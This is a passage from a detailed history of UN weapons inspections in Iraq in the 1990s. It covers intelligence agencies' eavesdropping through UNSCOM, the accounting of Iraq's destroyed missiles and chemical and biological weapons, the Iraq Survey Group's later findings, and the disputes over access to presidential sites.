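He also knew that the CIA was helping with inspections. Ritter says a CIA paramilitary specialist, whom he calls "Moe Dobbs", led a team that helped UNSCOM plan and carry out searches. The two organisations did not always want the same thing. After the gyroscopes were found in the Tigris, Ritter wanted to follow another shipment from Jordan into Iraq to see where it went. The CIA confiscated it, reportedly because it feared that Iraq would end up with the parts. David Kay called the relationship "a bargain with the devil", because intelligence agencies would eventually use the access for their own work.

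### Listening to Iraqi security radio

After Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM tried to catch Iraq moving material. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a sensitive site while a U-2 photographed the area. Other team members listened to the security units' radios, which might reveal where the units were taking any material. Ritter called the campaign "Shake the Tree".

Lynch reported in the Boston Globe on 6 January 1999 that the eavesdropping had begun in February 1996. Inspectors in Baghdad used scanners to pick up radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies, and British and Israeli analysts helped them interpret the conversations. Officials told Time magazine that inspectors also carried scanners around the country in backpacks. Lynch's sources said the United States supplied the equipment, but Time reported that Ritter had obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence.

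Ekéus would not discuss the details, but he said on the record that UN inspectors ran the operation. Ritter agreed about its first two years, answering "Hell, no" when asked whether the United States had been in charge.

The dispute is about 1998. Officials told Time that by then Butler was worried about what would happen if Iraq searched an inspector wearing a scanner. The British were tired of working through thousands of hours of recordings, 99 per cent of them useless. In March 1998 agents from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid unmanned devices around Baghdad. The devices sent signals by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland, where computers searched the conversations for key words.

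Ritter told Lynch that the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping, had taken over the operation in April with Butler's approval, and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing on the results by the time Ritter resigned. Butler called the claim that he had handed the operation to the Americans "completely false".

The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it acknowledged that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded transmissions by the security services. The Washington Post reported that the administration gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, since the same units guarded both the banned weapons and the regime.

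Ritter may not have known what Butler and Duelfer received, because the CIA had cut off his own access to the intercepts. Until 1998 UNSCOM's own staff had collected the recordings and asked governments to help interpret them. Even by the officials' account, an American agency then took over the collection and chose which parts UNSCOM would hear, and neither Butler nor Duelfer could check what it had left out.

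The officials who spoke to Time also conceded that the intercepts had been moderately useful for purposes other than disarmament, including finding possible bombing targets. They said the inspectors took the devices out in their baggage in December 1998. Lynch's sources believed the operation was still going on in January.

### The antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second operation, which was more damaging because UNSCOM had not asked for it. UNSCOM's monitoring cameras originally recorded on tape, and somebody had to drive to each site to change the tapes and batteries. In 1996 the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays that would send the pictures straight to Baghdad. According to the Post, the technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between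 Iraqi commanders and their troops.

Springer notes that, unlike the operation the administration had confirmed, this one ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information unrelated to banned weapons.

| | Security radio | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Units suspected of hiding weapons | Infantry and armoured forces and their commanders |
| Who in UNSCOM knew | Ekéus and Ritter; later Butler and Duelfer | Ekéus and Butler both denied knowing |
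| What the administration confirmed | It installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request | That it gathered intelligence in Iraq, but not the antennas |
| What depends on unnamed sources | How the 1998 devices worked and what UNSCOM received from them | The antennas and the technicians' employers |

White House spokesman David Leavy told reporters that everything the United States had done was "to support UNSCOM". CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that he would not comment on whether the United States had kept information from UNSCOM. Kofi Annan said he had no direct knowledge of American spying.

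The Post's story is probably right in outline. It drew on documents and on American officials, who had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing to their own side. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999), Butler accepted that people had "credibly argued" that somebody might have added an extra circuit to donated equipment. Ekéus told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment".

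Iraq had objected far less to UNSCOM's cameras than to its searches. If the Post was right, American intelligence had hidden its antennas in the camera system, and Iraq now had a reason to distrust the cameras too.

It is less clear whether anyone senior at UNSCOM knew about unauthorised American activity. Ritter told Frontline that he once reported suspicious activity to Duelfer, who advised him to "stop digging" and warned that he could get into trouble with the FBI. Ritter is the only source for this conversation, and he did not say it concerned the relays.

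### Ritter's changing complaints

When Ritter resigned on 26 August 1998, he mainly accused the Security Council of weakness. His letter to Butler denounced the Council's refusal to enforce its resolutions and criticised Annan, according to Arms Control Today. Usborne (1998), in *Resignation casts doubt on Iraq weapon inspections*, reported that Ritter also complained of British and American interference in his work. Butler later confirmed that the United States and others had raised concerns about Ritter's confrontational searches, and that he had discussed them with Annan. A week after resigning, Ritter told a Senate committee that Iraq "is not disarmed".

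By January 1999 Ritter was accusing the United States of having taken over UNSCOM. By the summer of 2000 he held that Iraq had been disarmed for all practical purposes by the time the inspectors left. He was then making a film about Iraq with a $400,000 line of credit from an Iraqi-American businessman, though he told Arms Control Today (*Former Weapons Inspector Returns to Iraq*, 2000) that he had complete control of its content. Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) describes his 2005 book as accusing the CIA of manipulating and sabotaging the UN's work.

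Butler told Frontline in 1999 that Ritter's explanations of what went wrong contradicted one another. Ritter's two complaints about Washington, that it discouraged provocative searches and that it used the inspectors to gather intelligence, are compatible, because a government that wants to avoid a crisis can do both. His statements about Iraq's weapons are much harder to reconcile.

Some of Ritter's claims are also better supported than others. Ekéus supports his account of who ran the listening before 1998. But Ritter's 1999 book, *Endgame*, also suggested that an inspection team with nine CIA officials might have orchestrated a coup attempt against Saddam in June 1996. Even Pipes, a sympathetic reviewer, called the claim of CIA misuse that month "totally unproven". The book attributed one cancelled inspection to a meeting between Butler and Madeleine Albright in Bahrain in March 1998,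 which Butler says never took place. Ritter's accounts of meetings he did not attend therefore need corroboration.

### The inspectors' reply

Former inspectors answered that they could have done little without outside help. Kay, who had intercepted the calutron convoy in 1991, doubted that he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. Ekéus said he accepted help from American agencies because he hoped it would let him uncover what Iraq was concealing.

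They also pointed out that Iraq had obstructed them from the start. When Ekéus accompanied the first chemical weapons team to Iraq's main production plant in 1991, he saw the remains of burned documents outside the laboratories. The convoy incident followed within weeks. The radio listening began almost five years later, so it cannot be why Iraq began to hide weapons, though it might be part of the reason Iraq resisted so fiercely in 1997 and 1998, when the searches came close to the units protecting Saddam.

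Butler added that the Council had told every state to assist UNSCOM, and that about 40 had done so, including Russia and France. He accused Russia of "shedding some crocodile tears", since he had no doubt that officials who worked with UNSCOM briefed their own governments. According to Time, Russia had sent a senior KGB officer. Butler told Scoblic that he knew of non-American staff who had leaked UNSCOM's reports to their governments. This is a fair answer to Russia, but in giving it Butler also conceded that UNSCOM could not make its borrowed staff keep their promises.

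Butler also said that UNSCOM had used less intelligence help in 1998 than in the two previous years, because he had refused some proposals that might have compromised it. Officials cited by Time dated the peak of UNSCOM's spying to March 1998. Both accounts could be true if Butler approved fewer operations but had less control over the one that remained. He told Frontline, "I can't know what I don't know," when speaking of anything done behind his back.

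That answer clears Butler of deliberate collusion, but the critics still have a good case about control, because UNSCOM had accepted equipment that it could not fully inspect from a government whose policy included removing Saddam. Ekéus later moved towards the critics' view. In July 2002 he told Swedish Radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections for their own political ends (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002). Within weeks, Iraq sent the interview to the UN with a covering letter that presented it as proof that American spies had joined UNSCOM as experts (Aldouri, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, 2002).

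### Lent staff and support in the Council

The 1999 spying revelations came after inspections had ended, but they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In April UN officials did not invite him to a Council briefing on Iraqi disarmament, although the report under discussion mostly covered UNSCOM's work. According to IPS's *UN Still Divided Over Iraq* (1999), most diplomats saw this as a sign of Russian anger, chiefly over Butler's December report on Iraqi cooperation, which had preceded the bombing. The spying reports did further damage.

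France, Russia and China had wanted to relax sanctions for years, so the revelations probably strengthened their argument rather than changing their position. Paul Hatt, a British defence official who served as an UNSCOM commissioner, believed that UNSCOM became less effective once the Council made its divisions public. He also suggests in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001) that different leadership might have handled those divisions better. American officials suspected members of Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler, and the first newspaper reports did draw on sources in Annan's office. This suggests a motive for the leak, but the administration confirmed the story's central fact.

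In January 2000, Annan nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. The United States strongly supported him, but the Council chose Hans Blix instead.

Celso Amorim's panel on Iraqi disarmament proposed a partial remedy in March 1999. It recommended that UNSCOM hire its inspectors through the UN wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments, and that it use monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the proposal did not come from opponents of the inspectors.

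A UN salary would have removed one obvious conflict of loyalty, but UNSCOM would still have lacked its own satellites and enough photo interpreters. It would also have needed its own engineers to build its relays, or to take donated ones apart and check for hidden antennas. In *A Semantic Game*, the former inspector Ritter accepted that nobody could guarantee that a UN team contained no spies, but he thought the UN could still make sure that its inspectors stayed within the Council's mandate.

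## What removed the weapons: the inspectors, the war or Iraq itself

Coalition aircraft had wrecked most of Iraq's chemical weapons factories before UNSCOM existed, and within weeks of the first inspections Iraq began blowing up hidden weapons on its own. UNSCOM therefore removed only some of the weapons that disappeared. Its own accounts make it possible to estimate, for most types of weapon, how much the war, the inspectors and Iraq each removed.

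### The secret destruction

The fullest account of what happened in the summer of 1991 comes from Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a former deputy head of Iraq's chemical weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion he spoke to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) relies heavily on him.

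Bilal said that at the end of June 1991, just after inspectors photographed the convoy near Fallujah, General Amer Rashid ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Bilal replied that this was impossible, and Rashid told him to use the air force and the missile force. According to Bilal, the uproar over the convoy had made Iraq's leaders afraid of another war with the United States.

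Most of the destruction took place in July. Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted missile parts and empty munitions in foundries, threw gyroscope parts into rivers and canals, and dumped 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX on the ground. They forgot about ten tonnes of a mustard gas ingredient in the city of Samarra, remembered it a month later and burned it.

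By the end of 1991 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq's declarations were incomplete, and in March 1992 Iraq admitted it. According to figures Butler later showed the Security Council, Iraq had declared 48 working long-range missiles but kept back another 85, and had declared 30 "special" warheads, made for chemical or biological agents, but kept back another 45. When it made the admission, Iraq said it had destroyed everything it had kept back, but it still did not mention its biological weapons.

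Iraq also kept hiding things. In April or May 1992, Iraqi teams dug up and melted some of the missile engine parts they had buried near Tikrit, then showed inspectors what was left at the site.

Iraq later told the Council that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded", in a letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. This was an exaggeration, because Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the destroyed missiles in late 1995 and produced papers for 527 chemical bombs. But it said it had decided in 1991 to destroy its biological weapons records, and it never supplied its warhead production records or an inventory of the rocket propellant. UNSCOM had to rely on scrap as evidence for much of the rest.

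### Counting 819 missiles

Long-range missiles were the easiest weapons to account for. Iraq had bought its Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and the supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the serial numbers of the engines. UNSCOM found no evidence of a second supplier. The starting total of 819 therefore did not depend on Iraq's word, which was unusual. In its January 1999 report to the United Nations, UNSCOM broke the total down as follows:

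| What happened to them | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the Iran–Iraq War | 516 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed some tests |
| Fired in the 1991 war | 93 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed nearly all firings |
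| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM watched |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, July and October 1991 | 85 | UNSCOM identified the remains of 83 engines |

UNSCOM dug up the last group of missiles in 1996 and 1997 and had the remains analysed in laboratories. In November 1997 its members said they were satisfied that Iraq had "effectively accounted for" 817 of the 819 missiles.

The result looks more precise than it is. Iraqi paperwork is the main evidence for the 593 missiles in the first three rows. A 1 per cent error in that paperwork would amount to about six missiles, three times the number still missing. UNSCOM also noted a small discrepancy over the missiles fired in 1991.

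Iraq had a better account of its missiles than the one it gave UNSCOM. The Iraq Survey Group recovered Iraqi papers that listed all 819 missiles by serial number and recorded what had happened to nearly all of them. Iraq had probably prepared the papers for technical talks in Baghdad in early 1998, but it reportedly never showed them to the UN. Its official account of the secret destruction seems to have come from the memories of more than a hundred soldiers and other witnesses.

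The papers accounted for 816 missiles and contained possible explanations for the other three. Iraqi officials thought one engine had replaced another in a test flight. They believed searchers had seen a part from each of the other two missiles in the debris in 1992, but nobody could find either part in 1996. Even with Iraq under occupation and its files open, the Survey Group still considered those two missiles unaccounted for, the same number as UNSCOM had.

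### Melted engines and broken warheads

UNSCOM had much more trouble with the missiles Iraq had tried to build itself. Iraq had made or imported engine parts from many sources and then destroyed them in ways that left little to count. When inspectors dug at the burial sites and found far fewer parts than Iraq had listed, Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing ones and melted them. UNSCOM then inspected the melted metal, but it could no longer count individual parts, so it tried to match the total weight. When the weight also fell short, Iraq said it had thrown the missing items into rivers. In July 1998, inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes Iraq said it had dumped.

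By then Iraq had presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than the 77 tonnes it said it had melted. The weight was consistent with Iraq's account but couldn't confirm it, because the same foundries had been melting other things at the time. Only 24 of the ingots showed signs of engine parts. Iraq had received 35 turbo pumps, which feed propellant into the engine, and the ingots contained traces of just three.

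UNSCOM eventually turned to assessing what Iraq had been able to build. Experts who met in Baghdad in July 1998 judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could have assembled a few engines, with difficulty, but could not make gyroscopes or assemble them from foreign parts. This assessment was less exact than a count but probably more useful, because it made a large secret force of Iraqi-built missiles unlikely even though UNSCOM could not trace the parts.

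UNSCOM had more success with the special warheads. Its teams found remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 that Iraq said it had destroyed without supervision. Iraq said that 25 of the 45 had held biological agents and that the other 20 had held only alcohol, which its crews would have mixed with a second ingredient to make nerve agent.

In 1998, laboratory tests of the fragments found chemicals that VX leaves behind when it breaks down. All three laboratories also found residues of decontamination chemicals, which Iraq should not have needed if the containers had held only alcohol. That October, international experts met and concluded that the results contradicted Iraq's declarations. Iraq continued to deny that it had ever put VX in a weapon.

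The traces were strong evidence that Iraq had lied about its VX programme, though they were no evidence that it still had VX, because the warheads had been scrap since 1991. UNSCOM had reason to worry about what else Iraq was lying about, but people outside UNSCOM could easily think that a finding about Iraq's weapons in 1990 described its weapons in 1998.

### Why the method failed for gas and germs

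Chemical agents have no serial numbers, and they leak and decay. Iraq had used most of its stock against Iran. It said it had produced a total of 3,859 tonnes, but UNSCOM could not verify production or use before 1988, partly because foreign suppliers would not say what they had sold.

Iraq's figures for chemical ingredients show how large the errors could be. Based on its figures for purchases and production, 5,650 tonnes of the main ingredients should have been left in January 1991, but Iraq declared only 3,915. It blamed poor records, spills and leaks for the gap of more than 1,700 tonnes. That may well be true, but a method with gaps that large can't rule out a hidden stock of a few tonnes of VX. Iraq said it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX, while outside experts calculated that it had had enough ingredients for 200 tonnes.

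UNSCOM had no reliable starting figure for Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq's production totals were estimates from memory, and it had not declared all the growth media it had bought. Iraq produced one page of a diary to show which agents had gone into which warheads. Another page of the same diary contradicted the first, and Iraq said it had recently destroyed the rest. UNSCOM also tested three of the bombs Iraq had destroyed. One that should have contained aflatoxin, a fungal poison, according to Iraq, tested positive for botulinum toxin instead.

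### The Iraq Survey Group

The Acronym Institute notes that after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group could go anywhere in the country. Its first leader, the former nuclear inspector David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found no weapons. He resigned in January 2004, and Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, took over and published the main report on 30 September.

The Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. Duelfer told a Senate committee that he could not settle every question about leftover stocks, but judged that such stocks "do not exist" (quoted by RFE/RL). In addenda published in March 2005, the group also covered leftover chemical weapons and judged an official transfer to Syria unlikely.

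Despite its access, the Survey Group examined only a limited part of Iraq. The country had at least 600,000 tonnes of munitions in more than 10,000 places. The group's experts reviewed about a tenth of them at most, and looters or American demolition teams had often reached the sites first. The group concentrated on places that American intelligence had linked to chemical weapons, including 11 depots where satellite images seemed to show crews moving chemical munitions before the war. Analysts had been suspicious partly because they took a type of water truck for a decontamination vehicle. The group recovered two of these trucks and found no trace of decontamination work. At Musayyib, the depot with the strongest evidence against it, a long investigation found no chemical weapons activity.

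The interview evidence was also limited. The Survey Group identified about 60 key chemical weapons experts and managed to speak to nearly 30 of them. None admitted to weapons work after 1991 or knew of anyone else who had done it. The group acknowledged that its dependence on Bilal was a weakness.

UNMOVIC (2004) also criticised this in its comments on the report. It pointed out that UN inspectors had already interviewed many of the same people, and that the main witness on VX appeared to be repeating what Iraq had declared. His testimony therefore did little to confirm Iraq's declarations independently, although it mattered that he still gave the same account after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen.

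### What became of the open questions

The table sets the main questions that UNSCOM left open in January 1999 beside what investigators found later.

| Open in January 1999 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 550 mustard shells that Iraq said it had lost | Most officials said they had burned by accident near Karbala; one said the Special Republican Guard still had them in early 2003 | Which account was true; UNMOVIC tested identical shells in 2003 and found very pure mustard |
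| Some 500 R-400 aerial bombs, too badly damaged to count | Iraq had destroyed its hidden R-400s where they lay; it had dropped a few on Shia rebels in March 1991 | The exact number, and which agents the biological ones had held |
| VX production in 1990, and the traces on warheads | Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes of spoiled VX, and had dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988 | The source of the traces; UNMOVIC saw no evidence offered for the bombing claim |
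| Seven Iraqi-built missiles | Iraq probably kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991 | Whether the seven had ever been usable |
| About 50 conventional warheads | The same conclusion about the missiles they would have fitted | Why diggers found no remains |
| Over 500 tonnes of missile propellant | The same conclusion about the missiles that would have used it | The quantity, since Iraq supplied no destruction records |
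| An air force document showing about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs used than declared | Further evidence of Iraqi deception | Whether the extra bombs had ever existed |
| The whole biological account | Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared; witnesses mostly said it destroyed its stock in 1991 | The quantity, and the fate of the seed stocks used to grow the agents |

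In February 2003 Iraq invited UN inspectors to watch it excavate the remains of R-400 bombs it had destroyed without them, and some of the bombs were found, as UNMOVIC (2004) described in a paper on Iraqi munitions. The excavation was an easy and fairly convincing way for Iraq to support its claim that it had destroyed the bombs, but it came twelve years late and only weeks before the invasion.

By September 2004 the Survey Group had also found 53 chemical munitions, all made before 1991. They included a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb, apparently treating it as an ordinary explosive. C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times in October 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. Many were corroded, and the finds clustered around the ruins of Iraq's main chemical weapons plant.

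Five thousand is far more than the 550 shells that UNSCOM and Iraq had argued over for years. The finds show that no one, quite possibly including the Iraqi government, had ever had an accurate count. UNSCOM itself had attributed differences of several hundred munitions to the difficulty of counting large piles. The finds don't show that Saddam had kept a secret arsenal, since the weapons had been abandoned and many were unusable.

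### How gaps became weapons

In October 2002 the CIA concluded that gaps in Iraq's accounts suggested a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, according to a Congressional Research Service report on Iraqi missiles. In mid-1996 an Iraqi general who had defected had put the number at about 40, according to the US Department of Defense. The Washington Institute reported that UNSCOM believed Iraq had between five and twelve.

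UNSCOM's 1999 figures give little support to an estimate of a few dozen missiles. The two missing imported missiles and the seven Iraqi-built ones add up to nine. The missing propellant could have supplied many more, but the quantity isn't suspicious in itself. Iraq declared that it had imported about 4.5 tonnes of the two main propellants for each missile. After the 1991 war it had 133 missiles and, by its own figures, 616 tonnes of propellant, or about 4.6 tonnes per missile. Iraq had no documents to prove these figures, but they are consistent with one another.

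*Misreading Intentions*, an internal CIA study completed in January 2006 and since declassified, examined the agency's own mistakes. It found that analysts had treated Iraqi evasions as signs of hidden weapons and had paid too little attention to what else a frightened dictatorship might want to protect. Iraq had made this mistake much more likely by secretly destroying weapons in 1991 and lying about it.

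The study partly excuses the CIA by stressing how badly Iraq behaved, but the missile estimate is a good example of the error the study describes. UNSCOM had said it could not confirm what had happened to certain items. By 2002 the CIA was treating these gaps as evidence that Iraq still had working missiles.

### What each of them removed

The next table uses UNSCOM's 1999 figures for what Iraq still had around the time of the 1991 war. Iraq supplied most of the totals, and UNSCOM could confirm only part of what Iraq said the war or Iraqi teams had destroyed.

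| Type | Lost in the 1991 war | Destroyed under supervision | Destroyed by Iraq alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported long-range missiles (133 left after the war) | None listed | 48 | 85 |
| Filled chemical and biological munitions (28,615) | 5,498 | 21,825 | 854 |
| Empty munitions (99,326) | 36,500 | 18,223 | 28,808 |
| Chemical agent in bulk (412.5 tonnes) | None listed | 411 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |
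| Main chemical ingredients (3,915 tonnes) | 823 tonnes | 2,610 tonnes | 242 tonnes |

(Some rows fall short of their totals, mainly because Iraq turned about 15,600 empty shells into ordinary ones and UNSCOM released some chemicals to civilian industry.)

UNSCOM inspectors supervised the destruction of about three quarters of Iraq's filled chemical munitions and almost all its bulk agent, but a smaller share of all munitions, filled and empty. Of the 88,000 in Amorim's total, they supervised the destruction of about 40,000 and accepted that the war or Iraq had destroyed the other 48,000 or so.

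Bombing did more damage to the factories than to the weapons. It destroyed or damaged most of Iraq's chemical production plants, and the Survey Group thought the war had crippled the programme. But UNSCOM still found 405 pieces of production equipment to destroy. It listed no imported missiles as lost to air attack, although the coalition had spent weeks hunting them.

Iraq itself destroyed most of the remaining missiles and all of the biological weapons it later declared, 157 bombs and 25 warheads. The 854 filled munitions it destroyed without inspectors included these biological weapons, so they mattered more than their number suggests, while most of what it gave UNSCOM was mustard shells and short-range sarin rockets. But Iraq kept its biological weapons plant at Al-Hakam until UNSCOM destroyed it in 1996. In the nuclear programme, inspectors got the reactor fuel out of the country, which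 bombing could not have done.

The inspectors were also partly responsible for much of the last column, since the Fallujah inspection prompted Iraq's order to destroy the weapons. Iraq would have had no obvious reason to destroy its best missiles that July without inspections, and the photographs of the convoy might have been merely embarrassing if Iraq had not faced the threat of another war. Ekéus was therefore right to claim some credit for the destruction of weapons his teams never saw, though Iraq's secrecy left UNSCOM unable to prove they were gone.

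Sanctions destroyed no weapons but made rebuilding them harder. The Survey Group believed that Iraq refrained from rebuilding mainly because it wanted sanctions lifted, and that it was also short of money and materials. It judged that by 2003 Iraq could have made large amounts of mustard gas within three to six months, but would have needed imported ingredients for nerve agents. UNMOVIC objected that the Survey Group's report did not consider what permanent monitoring could have done after sanctions ended. Iraq was under both sanctions and monitoring until 1998, so the evidence does not show which restrained it more.

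### When is a country disarmed?

In a 2000 article in Arms Control Today, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Scott Ritter argued that Iraq had achieved qualitative disarmament by 1997 despite the missing items. By this he meant that it no longer had a militarily meaningful ability to make or use the banned weapons. He argued that UNSCOM had become trapped in pursuing quantitative disarmament, which requires accounting for every weapon, component and document.

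He was right about the outcome. The distinction also makes good sense for missiles, because two missing Scuds, even if they existed, would not have been much of a force. UNSCOM had in effect applied the same idea when it stopped counting engine parts and asked what Iraq could build.

It works less well for biological weapons, since a few vials of seed stock can be enough to restart production. It also requires someone to decide how much capability is "meaningful", and Resolution 687 did not let the inspectors make that decision. Amorim's panel acknowledged that some uncertainty was inevitable in searching a whole country, and called the acceptable amount "a policy judgement". That left the decision to the Council, and by 1999 its members could not agree. Ritter also made his new case without having inspected anything since 1998, when he had argued the opposite.

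### Records that could settle the rest

Archives that are still closed may hold answers to some of the remaining questions. UNSCOM's files should contain the full laboratory results on the warhead fragments, which chemists could re-examine to see how VX residues got onto the fragments. The Survey Group published only a small part of what Iraqi officials told it, and its complete interview records might explain why one official contradicted the others about the 550 shells. Foreign companies and governments that never answered UNSCOM's questions could say how many munitions and how much of the chemical ingredients Iraq had bought. Captured Iraqi files might help account for the 6,000 bombs, but the American centre that gave scholars access to many of those files closed in 2015.

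Documents are less likely to settle what happened to the anthrax. Several Iraqis told the Survey Group that they had dumped it in 1991 at Radwaniyah, about three kilometres from one of Saddam's palaces, but no document supports their account. UNMOVIC thought soil samples from the site might support it.

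## What Iraq was protecting at the presidential sites

Iraq put up some of its strongest resistance to inspections years after it had destroyed its hidden weapons. In 1996 it stopped inspectors at guard headquarters around Baghdad, and in December 1997 it told them they could never enter Saddam Hussein's palaces. Iraq risked being bombed for these refusals, but it was probably not protecting weapons, since searches after 2003 found no hidden arsenal.

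### Searching the guards

For its first five years UNSCOM mostly looked for weapons, equipment and documents. In 1996 it also began to investigate the organisations that had hidden them. It did not accept Iraq's claim that only Hussein Kamel had kept hiding such material after 1991. In a United Nations report of April 1998, UNSCOM explained that it had to establish that Iraq had both stopped hiding the material and dismantled the means of doing so.

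This led inspectors to some of the best-guarded buildings in the country. The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) pointed out the difficulty: the Special Republican Guard both ran the concealment and protected the regime.

At 9 p.m. on Friday 8 March 1996, a team of more than 50 inspectors asked to enter the Ministry of Irrigation. Over the next week it also asked to enter a Republican Guard training institute, a Special Republican Guard headquarters and another Republican Guard site. It was looking for missiles, launchers and large boxes of documents. Iraq delayed the team at all four places, for up to 17 hours, according to a White House chronology.

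*Letter dated 17 March 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Hamdoon, 1996) conveyed Tariq Aziz's defence of the delays to the Security Council. Aziz wrote that the inspectors had found nothing they were looking for. He explained that officials had been away for the weekend and someone had to find the keys. He also argued that the delays made no difference, because inspectors had surrounded each building with their vehicles while helicopters photographed it. This argument is reasonable for missiles but much weaker for papers and computer files, which guards could destroy indoors.

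Aziz also said that 104 teams had worked in Iraq since the Ministry of Agriculture dispute of 1992 without asking to enter a headquarters of this kind. The March team visited nine other sites without problems, so Iraq was not obstructing inspection everywhere.

In June another team tried to inspect similar sites. Iraq turned it away from five Republican Guard facilities on grounds of national security, according to Reuters' *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access*. The Council demanded immediate access on 12 June. The next afternoon Iraq blocked the team at two military sites south-west of Baghdad. On 14 June an Iraqi pilot aboard UNSCOM's helicopter refused to let it fly over one of them, although nobody had objected to the flight plan the day before. The chief inspector's account is in United Nations (1996).

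Iraq had particular reason to be nervous that month because its security services were breaking up a CIA-backed coup plot.

Ekéus and Aziz settled the dispute on 22 June with a joint statement and a set of rules for "sensitive" sites. When Iraq declared a site sensitive, it had to let in a small group of inspectors at once and stop people from entering, leaving or moving around inside. UNSCOM accepted a smaller inspection team in return for faster access. Ekéus told reporters he was "convinced there is no standoff after these talks".

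Iraq blocked another team within a month, according to The Independent. In August Ekéus returned to Baghdad and told Aziz that, in the Council's view, the repeated refusals contradicted the joint statement (United Nations, 1996). Iraq had also begun calling some of the places UNSCOM wanted to inspect "presidential areas" that no foreigner could enter.

### The dispute over American inspectors

The next crisis affected ordinary monitoring as well as guarded buildings. On 29 October 1997 Aziz told the Council that Americans could no longer take part in UNSCOM's work and had a week to leave. On 3 November Iraq said a missile team could proceed without its American members. UNSCOM refused to work on those terms, and monitoring visits stopped until 22 November.

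Iraq used the time to move significant pieces of dual-use equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras. It also tampered with the cameras and turned away a team that had only come to change the cassettes in the chemical air samplers. On 13 November it ordered the Americans out immediately and refused to let them wait for a flight the next day, so eight inspectors drove through the night to Jordan. UNSCOM withdrew the rest.

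After Russian mediation, Iraq agreed on 20 November to let all the inspectors return. UNSCOM asked for information about the equipment Iraq had moved, and Iraq replied that the information was not necessary. When inspectors found that someone had cut the power cables to the cameras at one site, Iraq said a psychopath had done it. Richard Butler reported in January that UNSCOM had no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for anything banned.

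### The memorandum of February 1998

Butler went to Baghdad in mid-December 1997 to ask for access to all sites. Aziz answered that Iraq had five categories of site, and that inspectors could not enter or fly over the "presidential and sovereign" ones under any circumstances. According to IPS, Butler recalled Aziz speaking of eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings. In January Iraq stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, objecting to its mix of nationalities. It also proposed that UNSCOM not try to visit the palaces for three months.

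Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad in February 1998, while American forces gathered in the Gulf, and signed a memorandum with Aziz on the 23rd. *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) gave the Council the text. Iraq again promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. The usual procedures would apply everywhere except at eight presidential sites.

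Three of the eight presidential sites were in Baghdad: the Republican Palace, Radwaniyah and Sijood. The others were at Tikrit, Tharthar, Jabal Makhul, Mosul and Basra. A UN technical mission had surveyed the sites, and the memorandum adopted the mission's boundaries, so Iraq could no longer extend the limits of a palace compound whenever inspectors came near. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors inside. Annan promised only to bring the issue of sanctions to the Security Council's full attention.

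The Council endorsed the memorandum in Resolution 1154 on 2 March, unanimously according to the Acronym Institute. Annan (1998) set out detailed procedures in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*, which left the inspectors a good deal of control. Butler and the head of the IAEA would decide when a visit was necessary and when to notify Iraq. Each team needed at least two diplomats, who could observe and report but could not stop a search. Surprise visits were therefore possible in principle, provided that suitable diplomats were nearby.

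Access had already improved elsewhere. From 5 to 12 March, Ritter's team returned and entered every site it had chosen, including the Ministry of Defence. It followed an expanded version of the 1996 rules because Butler had concluded that the original ones did not work.

### A thousand buildings in eight days

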